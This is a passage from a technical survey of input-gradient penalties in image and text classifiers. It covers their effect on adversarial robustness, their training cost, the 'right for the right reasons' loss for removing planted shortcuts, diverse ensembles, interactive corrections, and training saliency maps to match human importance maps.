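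Etmann argues that the jumps in the penalty's derivative do little harm in practice, because training averages the penalty over many examples. In a small ReLU network fitted to a sine curve, the derivative with respect to one weight jumped for a single example, but looked almost smooth when he averaged it over 256 examples.

Averaging over inputs doesn't restore the missing signal, however. Suppose that $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the example above. The unit is on for half of the inputs, so the average penalty is 18. Lowering $b$ to −1.1 leaves the unit on for 45% of them and lowers the average to 16.2. The average penalty has a slope of 18 with respect to $b$, but double backpropagation returns 0 because it computes 0 for every input. For $w$ it returns 18, while the true slope is 27. Both results are wrong because double backpropagation leaves out the effect of units switching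 on or off as the parameters change.

Penalising the gradient of the loss does train the biases. With a squared error $(f-y)^2$ and $y = 2$, the loss gradient is $2(f-y)aw = 12$, which depends on $b$ through $f$. Gradient descent on the square of the loss gradient lowers $b$, which brings $f$ closer to the target. But lowering $b$ reduces the penalty by improving the fit, and when $f$ equals $y$ the loss gradient is zero however steep $f$ is.

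### When a smooth activation helps

Softplus replaces the slope $aw$ with $aw\,\sigma(\beta(wx+b))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the slope now depends on $b$. In the example, the derivative of the squared penalty with respect to $b$ is about 10.3 for $\beta = 1$ but only 0.03 for $\beta = 10$. At $\beta = 10$, the unit is so close to a ReLU that $b$ affects the slope only near the corner.

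We need a smooth activation to differentiate the input gradient with respect to the input again, as Ghorbani and colleagues did in their search for images with altered maps. We can train the weights with ReLU, but a smooth activation can still make a big difference.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) tested this on ResNet-50 in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*. They replaced the ReLUs in an ImageNet-trained network with GELU or SiLU, two smooth functions of a similar shape. After briefly retraining each version to recover its accuracy, they trained it for 50 epochs with an absolute penalty on the loss gradient. For comparison, they did the same with adversarial training. The robust accuracy in the table is the share of test images that the network still classified correctly after AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, had changed each pixel value by at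 most 4/255 of its range.

| Activation | Gradient penalty: ordinary accuracy (%) | Gradient penalty: robust accuracy (%) | Adversarial training: robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94 | 6.82 | 31.60 |
| GELU | 60.34 | 30.00 | 32.64 |
| SiLU | 61.84 | 30.58 | 33.40 |

Switching from ReLU to GELU added 23 points of robust accuracy with the gradient penalty, but only one point with adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues explain that the gradient of a ReLU network isn't differentiable everywhere, so gradient descent isn't guaranteed to lower the penalty. Even networks with smooth activations needed an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a small initial learning rate, because the size of the gradient changes drastically early in training.

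Gradient penalties can still work with ReLU. The penalty in this experiment was strong, and Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, made ReLU networks much more robust on CIFAR-10 by approximating the penalty differently.

### Squared and absolute penalties

For a single gradient entry $g$, the penalty $g^2$ has slope $2g$, while $|g|$ has slope 1 or −1 whatever the size of $g$. Suppose training could change $g$ directly, with a learning rate of 0.1. Starting from 10, the squared penalty moves $g$ to 8, while the absolute penalty moves it only to 9.9. Starting from 0.05, the squared penalty moves $g$ to 0.04, then to 0.032, and so on towards zero. The absolute penalty keeps overshooting zero, moving $g$ back and forth between 0.05 and −0.05.

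The overshooting comes from the kink at zero, where the absolute value has no derivative. PyTorch uses 0 as the derivative there, so an entry that is exactly zero stays at zero, but a step rarely lands on that value. Smaller steps reduce the problem, and so does replacing $|g|$ with $\sqrt{g^2 + \epsilon}$ for a small $\epsilon$. A Simple Gradient map contains the absolute value by definition, so the sum of its scores has this kink for every entry. Squaring the entries before adding them removes the kinks.

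The two penalties can also favour different models. Suppose that $x_2$ is always half of $x_1$, and a linear model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ has to output $x_1$. Any weights with $w_1 + 0.5w_2 = 1$ fit the data perfectly. The absolute penalty is lowest at $(1,\ 0)$, and the squared penalty is lowest at $(0.8,\ 0.4)$. The first model's map shows only $x_1$, while the second model's map shows both inputs.

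Finlay and Oberman derive each penalty from a different model of an attacker. If the attacker may change each pixel by up to $\epsilon$, the loss can rise by about $\epsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, which gives the absolute penalty and links it to adversarial training. If the attacker may make a change $v$ of any size, but $\|v\|^2/(2\delta)$ is subtracted from the rise in loss, the best change is $v = \delta g$. The net gain is then $\tfrac{\delta}{2}\|g\|^2$, which is the squared penalty. Both results assume that the loss is nearly linear over the range of the attack.

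### Time and memory

Most of the computing time goes into the layers' linear operations, such as convolutions. For a network with $L$ layers, Etmann counts $2L - 1$ of these in an ordinary training step and $4L - 1$ with a penalty on the loss gradient. Penalising the gradient of another output generally takes $5L - 2$, because the software can reuse less of the work. With 50 layers, the three counts are 99, 199 and 248, so a penalty should make training take about 2 to 2.5 times as long.

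Two measurements are consistent with this estimate. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, reported slightly more than twice the usual time per batch for small convolutional networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured 1.85 seconds per batch for a large vision transformer, compared with the usual 0.75. Adversarial training of the same model took 2.94 seconds per batch.

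The increase can be much smaller. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (Nagano, Fujii and colleagues, 2026) trained a VGG16 classifier on composite bird photos, and the penalty raised the time per epoch only from 140 to 150 seconds. Other work, such as loading the images, may have taken much of that time. Memory use rose from 10 to 14 GB because the software also has to store the first backward pass. Halving the batch size cut memory use to 7 GB but lengthened each epoch to 180 seconds. The researchers also had to compute the loss in 32-bit precision to prevent invalid values.

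Applying the penalty to only part of each batch saves time. *Dreaming Smoothly and Sample Efficiently with Gradient Penalized Latent Dynamics* (2026) uses this method in DreamerV3, an agent that learns partly from situations its own model predicts. Training typically took 1.2 to 1.3 times as long as without the penalty.

Finlay and Oberman avoid double backpropagation by measuring the slope with a small step. They compute the gradient once, scale it to length 1 to get a direction $d$, and treat $d$ as a constant. Then they approximate the penalty by

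$$\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\|^2 \approx \left(\frac{\ell(x + hd) - \ell(x)}{h}\right)^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $h$ is 0.01 in their experiments. This takes two ordinary backward passes. It was about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks of the size used for MNIST and about 50% faster on those for CIFAR-10. Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet took about 33 hours with the penalty and 20.3 without.

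The approximation also depends on changes that don't affect the exact gradient. If a ReLU switches on between $x$ and $x + hd$, the difference in loss depends on where it switches, so its bias can receive a training signal. Finlay and Oberman argue that the error in the approximation discourages the gradient from changing rapidly near the image. This may be one reason their ReLU networks became more robust.

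Other shortcuts work in special cases. Fel and colleagues note that forward-mode differentiation returns the derivative in a single pass when the penalty concerns only one direction of change in the input. Penalising the gradients of all $C$ classes normally requires $C$ double backpropagations. Etmann's algorithm for ReLU networks reduces the computation by almost a third by sharing some of the work between classes. Penalising the gradient of one random mixture of the outputs in each step takes even less computation.

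Adding random noise to the inputs is a still simpler substitute. If $f$ is linear near $x$ and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in each input, the average squared error is

$$(f(x) - y)^2 + \sigma^2\|\nabla f(x)\|^2,$$

so ordinary training on noisy inputs already includes a squared gradient penalty. Finlay and Oberman credit this equivalence to a 1995 paper by Christopher Bishop.

### What shrinking every gradient does

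A uniform penalty makes the output less sensitive to every part of the input, object and background alike. In a linear model, penalizing the output's squared gradient is the same as weight decay, the standard penalty on the squared weights. In a deep network, the penalty flattens the function around the training examples.

A small gradient doesn't by itself make a network robust. Dividing every logit by 10 makes the logit gradients ten times smaller, but it doesn't change any predicted class, so the same altered images still fool the network. The function may also be flat at the image and steep just beside it. For example, $100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.01)$ has a gradient of zero at $x = 0$ but reaches 4 at $x = 0.05$. Finlay and Oberman cover both problems with one condition. A prediction is safe from changes of size up to $\epsilon$ if

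$$\epsilon\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\| + \omega(\epsilon) \;\le\; \ell_0 - \ell(x),$$

where $\ell_0$ is the loss below which the prediction is certain to be correct, and $\omega(\epsilon)$ is the largest error of the linear approximation within that distance. The exact penalty directly reduces only $\|\nabla\ell(x)\|$.

In early experiments, Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small networks on images of digits, house numbers and letters, with a penalty on the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They then attacked the networks by shifting every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. The penalised networks were far more accurate than ordinary ones on images altered to fool other networks. But they still seemed vulnerable to images altered using their own gradients, and those images fooled all the other networks too.

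Ross and Doshi-Velez also ran a pilot study with 11 people, using other attacks that alter an image until the network gives it a wrong label chosen by the attacker. They asked the participants which label was most plausible for each altered digit. People chose the attacker's target label 2.0% of the time when the digit had been altered to fool an ordinary network, and 16.4% of the time when it had been altered to fool a penalised network. To fool the penalised network, the attack apparently had to make the image look more like the target digit. The penalised network's gradients also looked smoother, though Ross and Doshi-Velez made no quantitative claim about this.

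They also compared penalties on the input gradients of several outputs. Penalising the loss gradient gave slightly better robustness than penalising the gradient of the summed log-probabilities, which sometimes destabilised training.

Finlay and Oberman's gradient penalty came closer to matching adversarial training, on CIFAR-10 and against stronger attacks. When attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255, the error was 98.94% for an ordinary network, 58.69% with a strong gradient penalty and 46.02% with adversarial training. The penalised network took less than half as long to train as the adversarially trained one, but its error on unaltered images was 9.02%, compared with 4.36% for the ordinary network.

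Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues nearly closed the gap on ImageNet by applying double backpropagation with an absolute penalty to a Swin transformer, a vision model with smooth activations. The table gives its accuracy in per cent against attacks of different sizes.

| Training | Unaltered images | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
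| Adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

The penalised network was trained only on unaltered images, yet it reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255. This is strong evidence that the weak results of earlier penalties on ImageNet did not reflect an inherent limit of the approach. It also weakens an objection repeated in *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019), that gradient penalties constrain a network only very near its training examples. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 6.4 points, slightly less than with adversarial training.

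*Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) raises a different objection, based on reading logits as an implicit density of images. Penalising the gradient of one class's logit smooths the density of images within that class, but according to the paper, the network may still rely on non-robust features specific to the class. These are patterns that predict the label but can be disrupted by tiny changes to the image.

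A uniform penalty also gives the network no information about which pixels should matter. Nagano and colleagues tested this by measuring how well their bird classifier located the birds. It scored 62.3% without a penalty and 61.1% with a penalty on the whole image. The score rose to 65.1% when they penalised each class's gradient only in the parts of the composite photo that came from the other class's photo.

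## Does penalising gradients on irrelevant inputs stop a model using shortcuts?

A uniform gradient penalty treats relevant and irrelevant parts of the input alike. If someone marks the parts of each training input that should not influence the answer, this mask can limit the penalty to those parts. Ross and colleagues proposed this in 2017, and most later methods for correcting a network through its explanations build on their loss.

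### The "right for the right reasons" loss

For inputs $n$, features $d$ and classes $k$, the loss is

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log P_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log P_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2}_{\text{weight decay}}.$$

The "right answers" term is the usual cross-entropy, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the "right reasons" term, the mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 if feature $d$ should be irrelevant for input $n$, and 0 otherwise. The term takes the gradient of the summed log-probabilities, keeps only the entries where the mask is 1, and sums their squares. Weight decay keeps the network's weights $\theta_i$ small.

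The mask has a separate row for each input, so a pixel can be irrelevant in one image and relevant in another. A row of zeros switches off the penalty for that input, so people don't have to annotate every example. A mask of all ones penalises the whole gradient.

A small model shows why this can work. Let the logit difference between two classes be $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $x_1$ is the feature we want the model to use and $x_2$ is a shortcut. In the training data, both features are 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The weights $(2,\ 2)$ and $(4,\ 0)$ both give $z = \pm 4$, so they have the same cross-entropy. Weight decay slightly favours $(2,\ 2)$, which relies on both features. The "right reasons" term for $x_2$ is about 3.7 per example at $(2,\ 2)$ and zero at $(4,\ 0)$, so a large enough $\lambda_1$ makes the model stop using the shortcut without losing any training accuracy.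 When the features disagree, as at $(1,\ -1)$, the weights $(2,\ 2)$ give $z = 0$, which favours neither class, while $(4,\ 0)$ still gives $z = 4$.

Ross and colleagues considered training models to have large gradients on relevant features instead. They rejected this because those gradients should often be small far from the decision boundary, and because nobody knows in advance how large they ought to be. The second reason applies both to the gradient of a probability and to the gradient of the summed log-probability, which their loss uses. The first fits the probability better, because the gradient of the summed log-probability doesn't shrink as a model becomes confident.

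Another possible reason is that a model can increase such a reward by scaling up all its weights, without changing the balance between inputs. Doubling the small model's weights from $(2,\ 2)$ to $(4,\ 4)$ makes the gradient for $x_1$ larger, but the model still relies equally on $x_1$ and $x_2$ and is still undecided at $(1,\ -1)$.

Ross and colleagues preferred a soft penalty to the simpler option of deleting the marked features from the data, because human annotations may be imprecise. With a soft penalty, a network can still use a wrongly marked feature if it reduces the cross-entropy enough. Nobody has to decide what to put in place of a deleted region, either.

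### Setting the penalty without clean data

The usual way to choose a setting such as $\lambda_1$ is to try several values and keep the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set. This fails if the validation data contain the same shortcut, because a network that relies on the shortcut then gets the best score. In the small model, $(2,\ 2)$ and $(4,\ 0)$ would be equally accurate on such data.

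Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the "right answers" and "right reasons" terms are about equal in size. When they checked this rule on test data without the shortcut, accuracy was highest where the two terms started out similar in size. A $\lambda_1$ ten times too large or too small made little difference, but a far larger one made the cross-entropy negligible by comparison, and the network's predictions became random. In most of their experiments, $\lambda_1$ was 1,000 and $\lambda_2$ was 0.0001.

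The rule is useful in practice because it needs no clean data. In many later comparisons, researchers instead choose the penalty weight by accuracy on data where they have already broken the shortcut. Their results therefore show what a method can achieve with a well-chosen weight, and a user without such data may do worse.

### Three planted shortcuts

All the 2017 experiments used a network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLU units. On ordinary MNIST digits, it reached 96% test accuracy. For Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues added a 4-by-4 grey square to a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade was $255 - 25y$ for digit $y$, so it revealed the digit. In the test images, the shade was random. The network's training accuracy rose to 99.6%, but its test accuracy fell to 55%. When they marked the squares as irrelevant and penalised the input gradients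 there, test accuracy returned to the level on ordinary MNIST.

The Iris-Cancer dataset combines two standard datasets into 100 rows. Each row contains four measurements of an iris flower and 30 measurements from a breast tumour, paired so that the flower's species always matches the tumour's diagnosis. The network scored 92% on average over 350 random splits into training and test rows, but only 81% when the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test rows. When training penalised gradients on the flower measurements, accuracy was nearly identical with and without them.

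These results are strong, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers planted the shortcuts themselves, so the masks were exact, and the remaining features were enough to predict the label. In Iris-Cancer, anyone who knew which four columns to penalise could instead have deleted them before training.

The researchers used the third dataset, Toy Color, to test whether the penalty could determine which of two equally valid rules a network learns. Its images are 5 by 5 pixels in four possible colours. In one class, the four corners all have the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. In the other class, neither is true. The network learned the corner rule every time the researchers trained it from a new random start. When they penalised gradients on the corners, it learned the top-row rule, although over a wide range of settings it used a mixture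 of both.

Getting the model to switch rules took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough when every training batch included annotated examples. This is probably because the penalty acts only on annotated images, and with 50 of them spread over the whole dataset, a batch of 256 would contain fewer than one on average.

A mask that penalised gradients on every pixel except the corners also reduced the number of training images needed. The network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without a penalty. But penalising gradients on only the corners lowered accuracy until the training set was large enough. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule may be harder to learn, since its three pixels can all have different colours in 24 ways, while the four corners can match in only four.

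### Find another explanation

Often nobody knows which features are shortcuts. For this case, Ross and colleagues proposed "find another explanation", which builds the mask from the gradients of earlier models:

1. Train a model without a mask.
2. For each training input, mark every feature whose absolute gradient is at least a fraction $c$ of the largest one.
3. Train a new model from scratch with a penalty on the marked features.
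4. Add the new model's largest gradients to the mask and repeat.

With the usual cutoff of $c = 0.67$, step 2 marks 2 to 5% of the features. The process stops when accuracy drops or the gradients no longer change. It produces a series of models that fit the training data in different ways, and an expert inspects them and picks one.

On Toy Color, the first model used the corner rule and the second used the top-row rule. The third had noisy gradients and did no better than chance, as expected, because the dataset has only two rules. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover the baseline accuracy without a human mask. On Iris-Cancer, the later models relied less on the flower measurements and were more accurate on test rows that lacked those measurements.

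A later model isn't always better. By the last repetition on Decoy MNIST, the network had gone back to using the grey squares in some cases. On a set of newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity, training accuracy mostly stayed high across models, but test accuracy was unstable. The method produces alternative models, but choosing between them still requires knowledge that isn't in the training data.

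*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) describes a simple case where the method fails. Suppose two features both separate the classes, and the first model uses them equally. Their gradients are then equally large, so the mask covers both after a single round. The penalty on the next model is therefore uniform and doesn't favour one feature over the other. Ross's solution is to train several models at once and penalise similarity between their gradients. In his example, one model then used only the horizontal feature and the other only the vertical one.

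### Training diverse models together

Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, developed this idea for groups of models that vote on an answer. Let $f$ and $g$ be two models' log-odds for the same input. If we move the input a small distance $\epsilon$ along the gradient of $g$, the output of $f$ changes by about

$$f(x + \epsilon\nabla g) - f(x) \approx \epsilon\,\nabla f\cdot\nabla g.$$

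This is zero when the two gradients are perpendicular, so the change that most affects one model has no first-order effect on the other. The penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients:

$$\cos^2(\nabla f, \nabla g) = \frac{(\nabla f\cdot\nabla g)^2}{\|\nabla f\|^2\,\|\nabla g\|^2}.$$

Because of the division, a model can't lower the penalty just by making its gradient smaller. With $D$ input features, at most $D$ models can have mutually perpendicular gradients.

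The researchers trained such groups of models on five standard datasets and compared them with ordinary groups, whose models differed only in their random starting weights. They measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. When they trained on the half of the examples nearest the origin and tested on the rest, AUC rose from 0.87 to 0.96 on radar data and from 0.92 to 0.96 on mushrooms. On the other three datasets it changed by 0.01 or less. Training took about 1.5 times as long.

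Predictions of hospital deaths also improved when training data were scarce. With 1,000 training examples, AUC rose from 0.684 to 0.711, but with the full set of more than a million visits, it was 0.750 either way. Clinicians had been puzzled that ordinary networks associated high creatinine, a sign of kidney failure, with a slightly lower risk of death. One of the diverse models correctly associated it with a higher risk. The ordinary networks had apparently obscured this link because creatinine overlaps with other signs of kidney trouble.

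*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) applied a similar penalty to a harder image problem. Each image combined four small pictures, showing a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. All four pictures predicted the label in the training images, but only one did in each of the four test sets. The table shows the accuracy of the best model in each group on each test set, where 50% is chance.

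| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| Penalty on absolute gradients | 98.9 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 49.9 |
| 96 models with different gradients | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |
| Trained with only that picture predictive | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

Whatever their starting weights, the ordinary networks relied only on the digit, the easiest picture to learn. A uniform gradient penalty didn't change this. The penalty on similar gradients produced models that used the other pictures, although getting the best results required dozens of models.

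The benefit was smaller on photographs of people doing six activities, where the places in the test photos differed from those in training. The best model's accuracy rose from 64.9% to 67.1%, but an ordinary squared gradient penalty gave 67.0%, so most of that gain doesn't depend on making the models differ from one another.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, explain why so many models were needed. An image has thousands of pixels, so two gradients can be perpendicular just because each model is sensitive to a few different pixels of the same digit. They added a penalty for gradients that point away from the changes that occur in real images, and learned those changes by fitting a separate model to unlabelled images. With eight models, the average over the four test sets rose from 63.0% to 76.2%. Without the added penalty, even 1,024 models reached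 only 71.9%.

Retraining each model on only the pixels where its gradient had been larger than the other models' then raised the average to 84.8%. This is close to the 85.5% that the same kind of network achieved when trained on data like the test sets. However, the unlabelled pictures included the test images, which contain the combinations missing from the training set. A user of this method would need unlabelled pictures with those combinations.

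Both papers report results for the model that did best on each test set, which assumes that someone already knows which model to choose. When the shortcut and the intended feature are equally predictive in training, accuracy on ordinary validation data doesn't show which one a model relies on. A small labelled sample from the setting where the model will be used may be enough to choose well. On tissue images from hospitals not seen in training, Teney and colleagues found that accuracy on 1% of the test images almost perfectly predicted each model's accuracy on the rest.

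### Other explanations and corrections by users

The 2017 loss doesn't have to use the input gradient. Researchers have replaced it with GradCAM maps, for example, and with influence functions, which estimate how changes to the training data would alter the network. Text models have a variant based on Integrated Gradients, which Liu and Avci introduced in 2019. *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification* (2025) uses a version with the loss

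$$\sum_i (a_i - t_i)^2,$$

where $a_i$ is a word's attribution averaged over all classes, and $t_i$ is 1 for words that should matter and 0 for the rest. Unlike the 2017 loss, this one sets a target size for the relevant words. The averaging would also make no sense for probabilities. They always add up to one, so their attributions would cancel to zero for every word.

Other methods let users correct a model while it is learning. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, describe them as a loop with four steps:

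- **Select:** the program picks an example, at random or by a rule such as the model's uncertainty.
- **Explain:** it shows the user the prediction and a map of the features behind it.
- **Obtain:** the user corrects the label if necessary and marks any region that the model shouldn't have used.
- **Revise:** the program retrains the model with this feedback.

The revision can penalise reliance on the marked region, reward reliance on the right region, or add counterexamples to the training data. A counterexample is a copy of the image with the same label but with the marked region changed, for instance to random values.

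Selecting only uncertain examples could miss many shortcuts, because a shortcut can make a model both confident and correct. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) usefully selects high-confidence examples as well as uncertain ones. It then compares counterexamples with a version of the 2017 loss.

### How the corrections compare

Friedrich and colleagues tested six methods with a convolutional network on Decoy MNIST and on a Fashion MNIST version of it. Besides accuracy, they measured the percentage of pixels in the shortcut area that a map scores above a threshold. The last two columns show this percentage for Decoy MNIST, using input gradients and LIME. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple model to the network's predictions on altered copies of the input. The paper abbreviates input gradients as IG, which elsewhere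 usually means Integrated Gradients.

| Correction | Accuracy, Decoy MNIST | Accuracy, Decoy Fashion MNIST | Highlighted by input gradients | Highlighted by LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9 | 58.3 | 23.1 | 59.8 |
| Penalty on input gradients | 98.8 | 89.4 | 0.0 | 32.1 |
| Penalty on GradCAM | 97.4 | 78.6 | 11.9 | 33.3 |
| Penalty on influence functions | 99.1 | 87.6 | 2.0 | 37.7 |
| Penalty on contextual decomposition | 97.1 | 76.7 | 15.0 | 37.9 |
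| Reward on GradCAM | 96.6 | 58.2 | 11.9 | 53.8 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9 | 87.7 | 7.3 | 36.9 |

Contextual decomposition tracks how much of each layer's signal comes from a chosen region. Without the grey squares, the network scored 98.8% on the digits and 89.1% on the clothes, so the penalty on input gradients fully restored its accuracy on both. The reward did not improve accuracy on the clothes. This supports Ross and colleagues' choice of a penalty, although the reward also used a different kind of map, GradCAM, which was less effective as a penalty too.

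The penalty on input gradients removed the square from the gradient map completely, but LIME still highlighted about a third of it. Friedrich and colleagues warn that such methods overfit to the explanation they train on. Here, though, the network may rely on the square less than LIME suggests. The squares have random shades in the test images, so heavy reliance on them would have reduced accuracy, which did not drop.

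When the mask covered only half of each square, the input-gradient penalty still raised accuracy on Decoy MNIST by 19.6 points, compared with 19.9 for a full mask. This is surprising, because the uncovered half has the same shade and reveals the digit just as well. On the clothing images, the gain fell from 31.1 to 24.2 points. The gain from counterexamples fell much more on the digits, from 20 to 6.7 points, because the altered copies still contained half of the square.

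A mask on an unimportant part of the image should not affect accuracy. With the input-gradient penalty, such a mask raised accuracy on the digits by only 3.3 points. With the penalty on contextual decomposition, it raised accuracy by 17.8 points, compared with 18.2 for the correct mask, so most of the improvement from that penalty evidently did not come from the information in the mask.

The input-gradient penalty needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the shortcut, and it could also repair a network that had already trained for 50 epochs with the shortcut. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers switched on the penalty, then recovered. In all of these tests, the researchers generated the masks instead of collecting them from real users, so the results don't show whether people would notice a shortcut in a map or mark it accurately.

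Removing a known shortcut can also expose another. When the network was trained to ignore coloured patches in photographs of skin lesions, its saliency maps highlighted the dark corners of the images. None of the methods improved accuracy on these photographs.

### Penalising a neighbourhood

The 2017 loss controls the gradient only at the training inputs, so a slightly different shade in the shortcut region can still change the network's output. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest masked gradient within a neighbourhood of each input:

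$$\lambda\max_{\|\xi\|<\epsilon}\big\|A\odot\nabla_x f(x + A\odot\xi)\big\|.$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors, so the search changes only the features that the mask marks. If the masked gradient has length at most $\delta$ throughout this neighbourhood, changing the marked features by a distance of up to $\epsilon$ can change the output by at most $\delta\epsilon$.

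Finding the exact maximum is too slow for a large network, so the researchers tried three substitutes: taking the largest gradient among random samples, searching with gradient ascent, and computing an upper bound. They report about 20% fewer test errors than the best earlier methods, and masks on 20% of the training examples were enough. They also argue that the original loss works well only with strong weight decay, which makes the whole function smoother but also limits learning from the relevant features.

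### When the shortcut is not a small square

A grey square in a corner is easy to mask. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) compared this kind of shortcut with ones that are harder to separate from the object. They placed Fashion MNIST clothes on photographic backgrounds and created three versions of the dataset. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner in one version, the type of background in another, and a colour cast over the whole image in the third. It agreed with the label in 50, 80 or 95% of the training images, and the mask marked everything outside the garment as irrelevant.

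They trained an 18-layer ResNet with several corrections, chose each penalty weight by accuracy on images with random shortcuts, and measured how much that accuracy changed. Penalties on the gradient map raised it by at most 1.6 percentage points on average, even though they increased the garment's share of the map's total by up to 14 points. Training the network on both the original images and copies that showed only the garment raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

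These gains are much smaller than the 41 points that the penalty recovered on the original Decoy MNIST, partly because the averages include weak shortcuts, which left little to correct. The improvements were clearest when the shortcut agreed with the label most often.

The type of shortcut also mattered. Training on the garment alone worked best for corner squares and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the label, because it removes both. It helped less with the colour cast. The gradient penalties came closer to matching it there, though their gains were still small and inconsistent. The cast tints the garment as well as the background, so a network can read the colour from pixels that the mask marks as relevant.

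## Can training make saliency maps clearer or closer to human ones?

A mask marks the inputs where the gradient should be small and doesn't constrain the rest of the map. A human importance map rates every pixel, so a saliency loss can train a network to bring its whole map closer to the human one. Other training methods use no human input and aim only for a cleaner map, with a few strong pixels instead of scattered specks.

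### Human maps from a game

*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) uses human maps from a game called ClickMe. A player selects the parts of an ImageNet photo that seem most important for recognising the object. These parts appear on a blank canvas, and the player's partner, a neural network called VGG16, tries to name the object from them as quickly as possible. A pixel's importance is the probability that a player clicked it. The game produced maps for 196,499 images. An older version called Clicktionary, in which both players were human, produced more reliable maps but only for 200 images.

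The players mostly chose the faces of animals and the parts of objects that people use, such as the blade of a shovel. Before training any networks, the researchers compared these choices with the gradient maps of 84 existing ones. For each image, they computed the rank correlation between the players' map and the network's, then divided it by 0.66, the correlation between the average maps of two random halves of the players. A score of 100% therefore means that a network's maps match the players' maps as closely as the two halves' maps match each other.

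The best network, DenseNet121, scored 38%. ConvNext classified images most accurately, at 85.8%, but its maps scored only 22%. Among the newer networks, the more accurate ones tended to agree less with the human maps. As a control, the researchers used the average of all the ClickMe maps as the prediction for every image. This average is brightest in the middle, where photographers tend to put the object. Only half of the 84 networks scored higher than the control.

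### The neural harmonizer

The neural harmonizer adds a term to the training loss that pulls the network's gradient map $g$ towards the human map $h$:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\,z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(h))^+\big\|_2 + \lambda_2\sum_j\theta_j^2.$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy and the last term is weight decay. $P_i$ produces the map at scale $i$, and each scale's map is a blurred and shrunken copy of the one before. The function $z$ standardises a map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the superscript $+$ sets negative values to zero. Since $g$ is an input gradient, minimising this loss requires double backpropagation.

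The coarser scales help when the two maps nearly agree. Suppose people click a dog's eye and the network's gradient peaks a few pixels away. At full resolution the two peaks don't overlap, so the loss is as high as if the network's peak were on the far side of the photo. After enough blurring the nearby peaks overlap, and the loss falls as they move closer.

Standardisation is necessary because one map contains click probabilities and the other contains derivatives, whose size changes during training. Without it, a network could change the loss a lot by making all its gradients larger or smaller.

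But standardisation also removes the zero point. For example, a human map with the values $(0, 0, 1, 3)$ and a network map with the values $(2, 2, 3, 5)$ both become $(-0.82, -0.82, 0, 1.63)$, so the loss is zero, although the network still responds to the first two pixels 40% as strongly as to the last. Blurring doesn't reveal the difference, because the two maps still differ only by a constant at every scale. The harmonizer therefore controls where the map is strongest, but unlike the penalty of Ross and colleagues, it doesn't push the gradient on irrelevant pixels to zero.

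Fel and colleagues trained VGG16, ResNet50, EfficientNetB0 and a vision transformer (ViT) this way. They used all the ImageNet training images but applied the extra term only to those with a human map. Training took about a day on eight Google TPU cores.

The agreement between the ViT's maps and human ones rose from 28.7% to 72.6% (a raw correlation of about 0.19 to 0.48), and its classification accuracy rose by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet50 also improved in both respects, while EfficientNetB0 gained a lot of agreement but hardly any accuracy. Without the extra term, the training recipe matched the published accuracy of ResNet50 and VGG16, so the recipe alone probably doesn't explain those two networks' gains.

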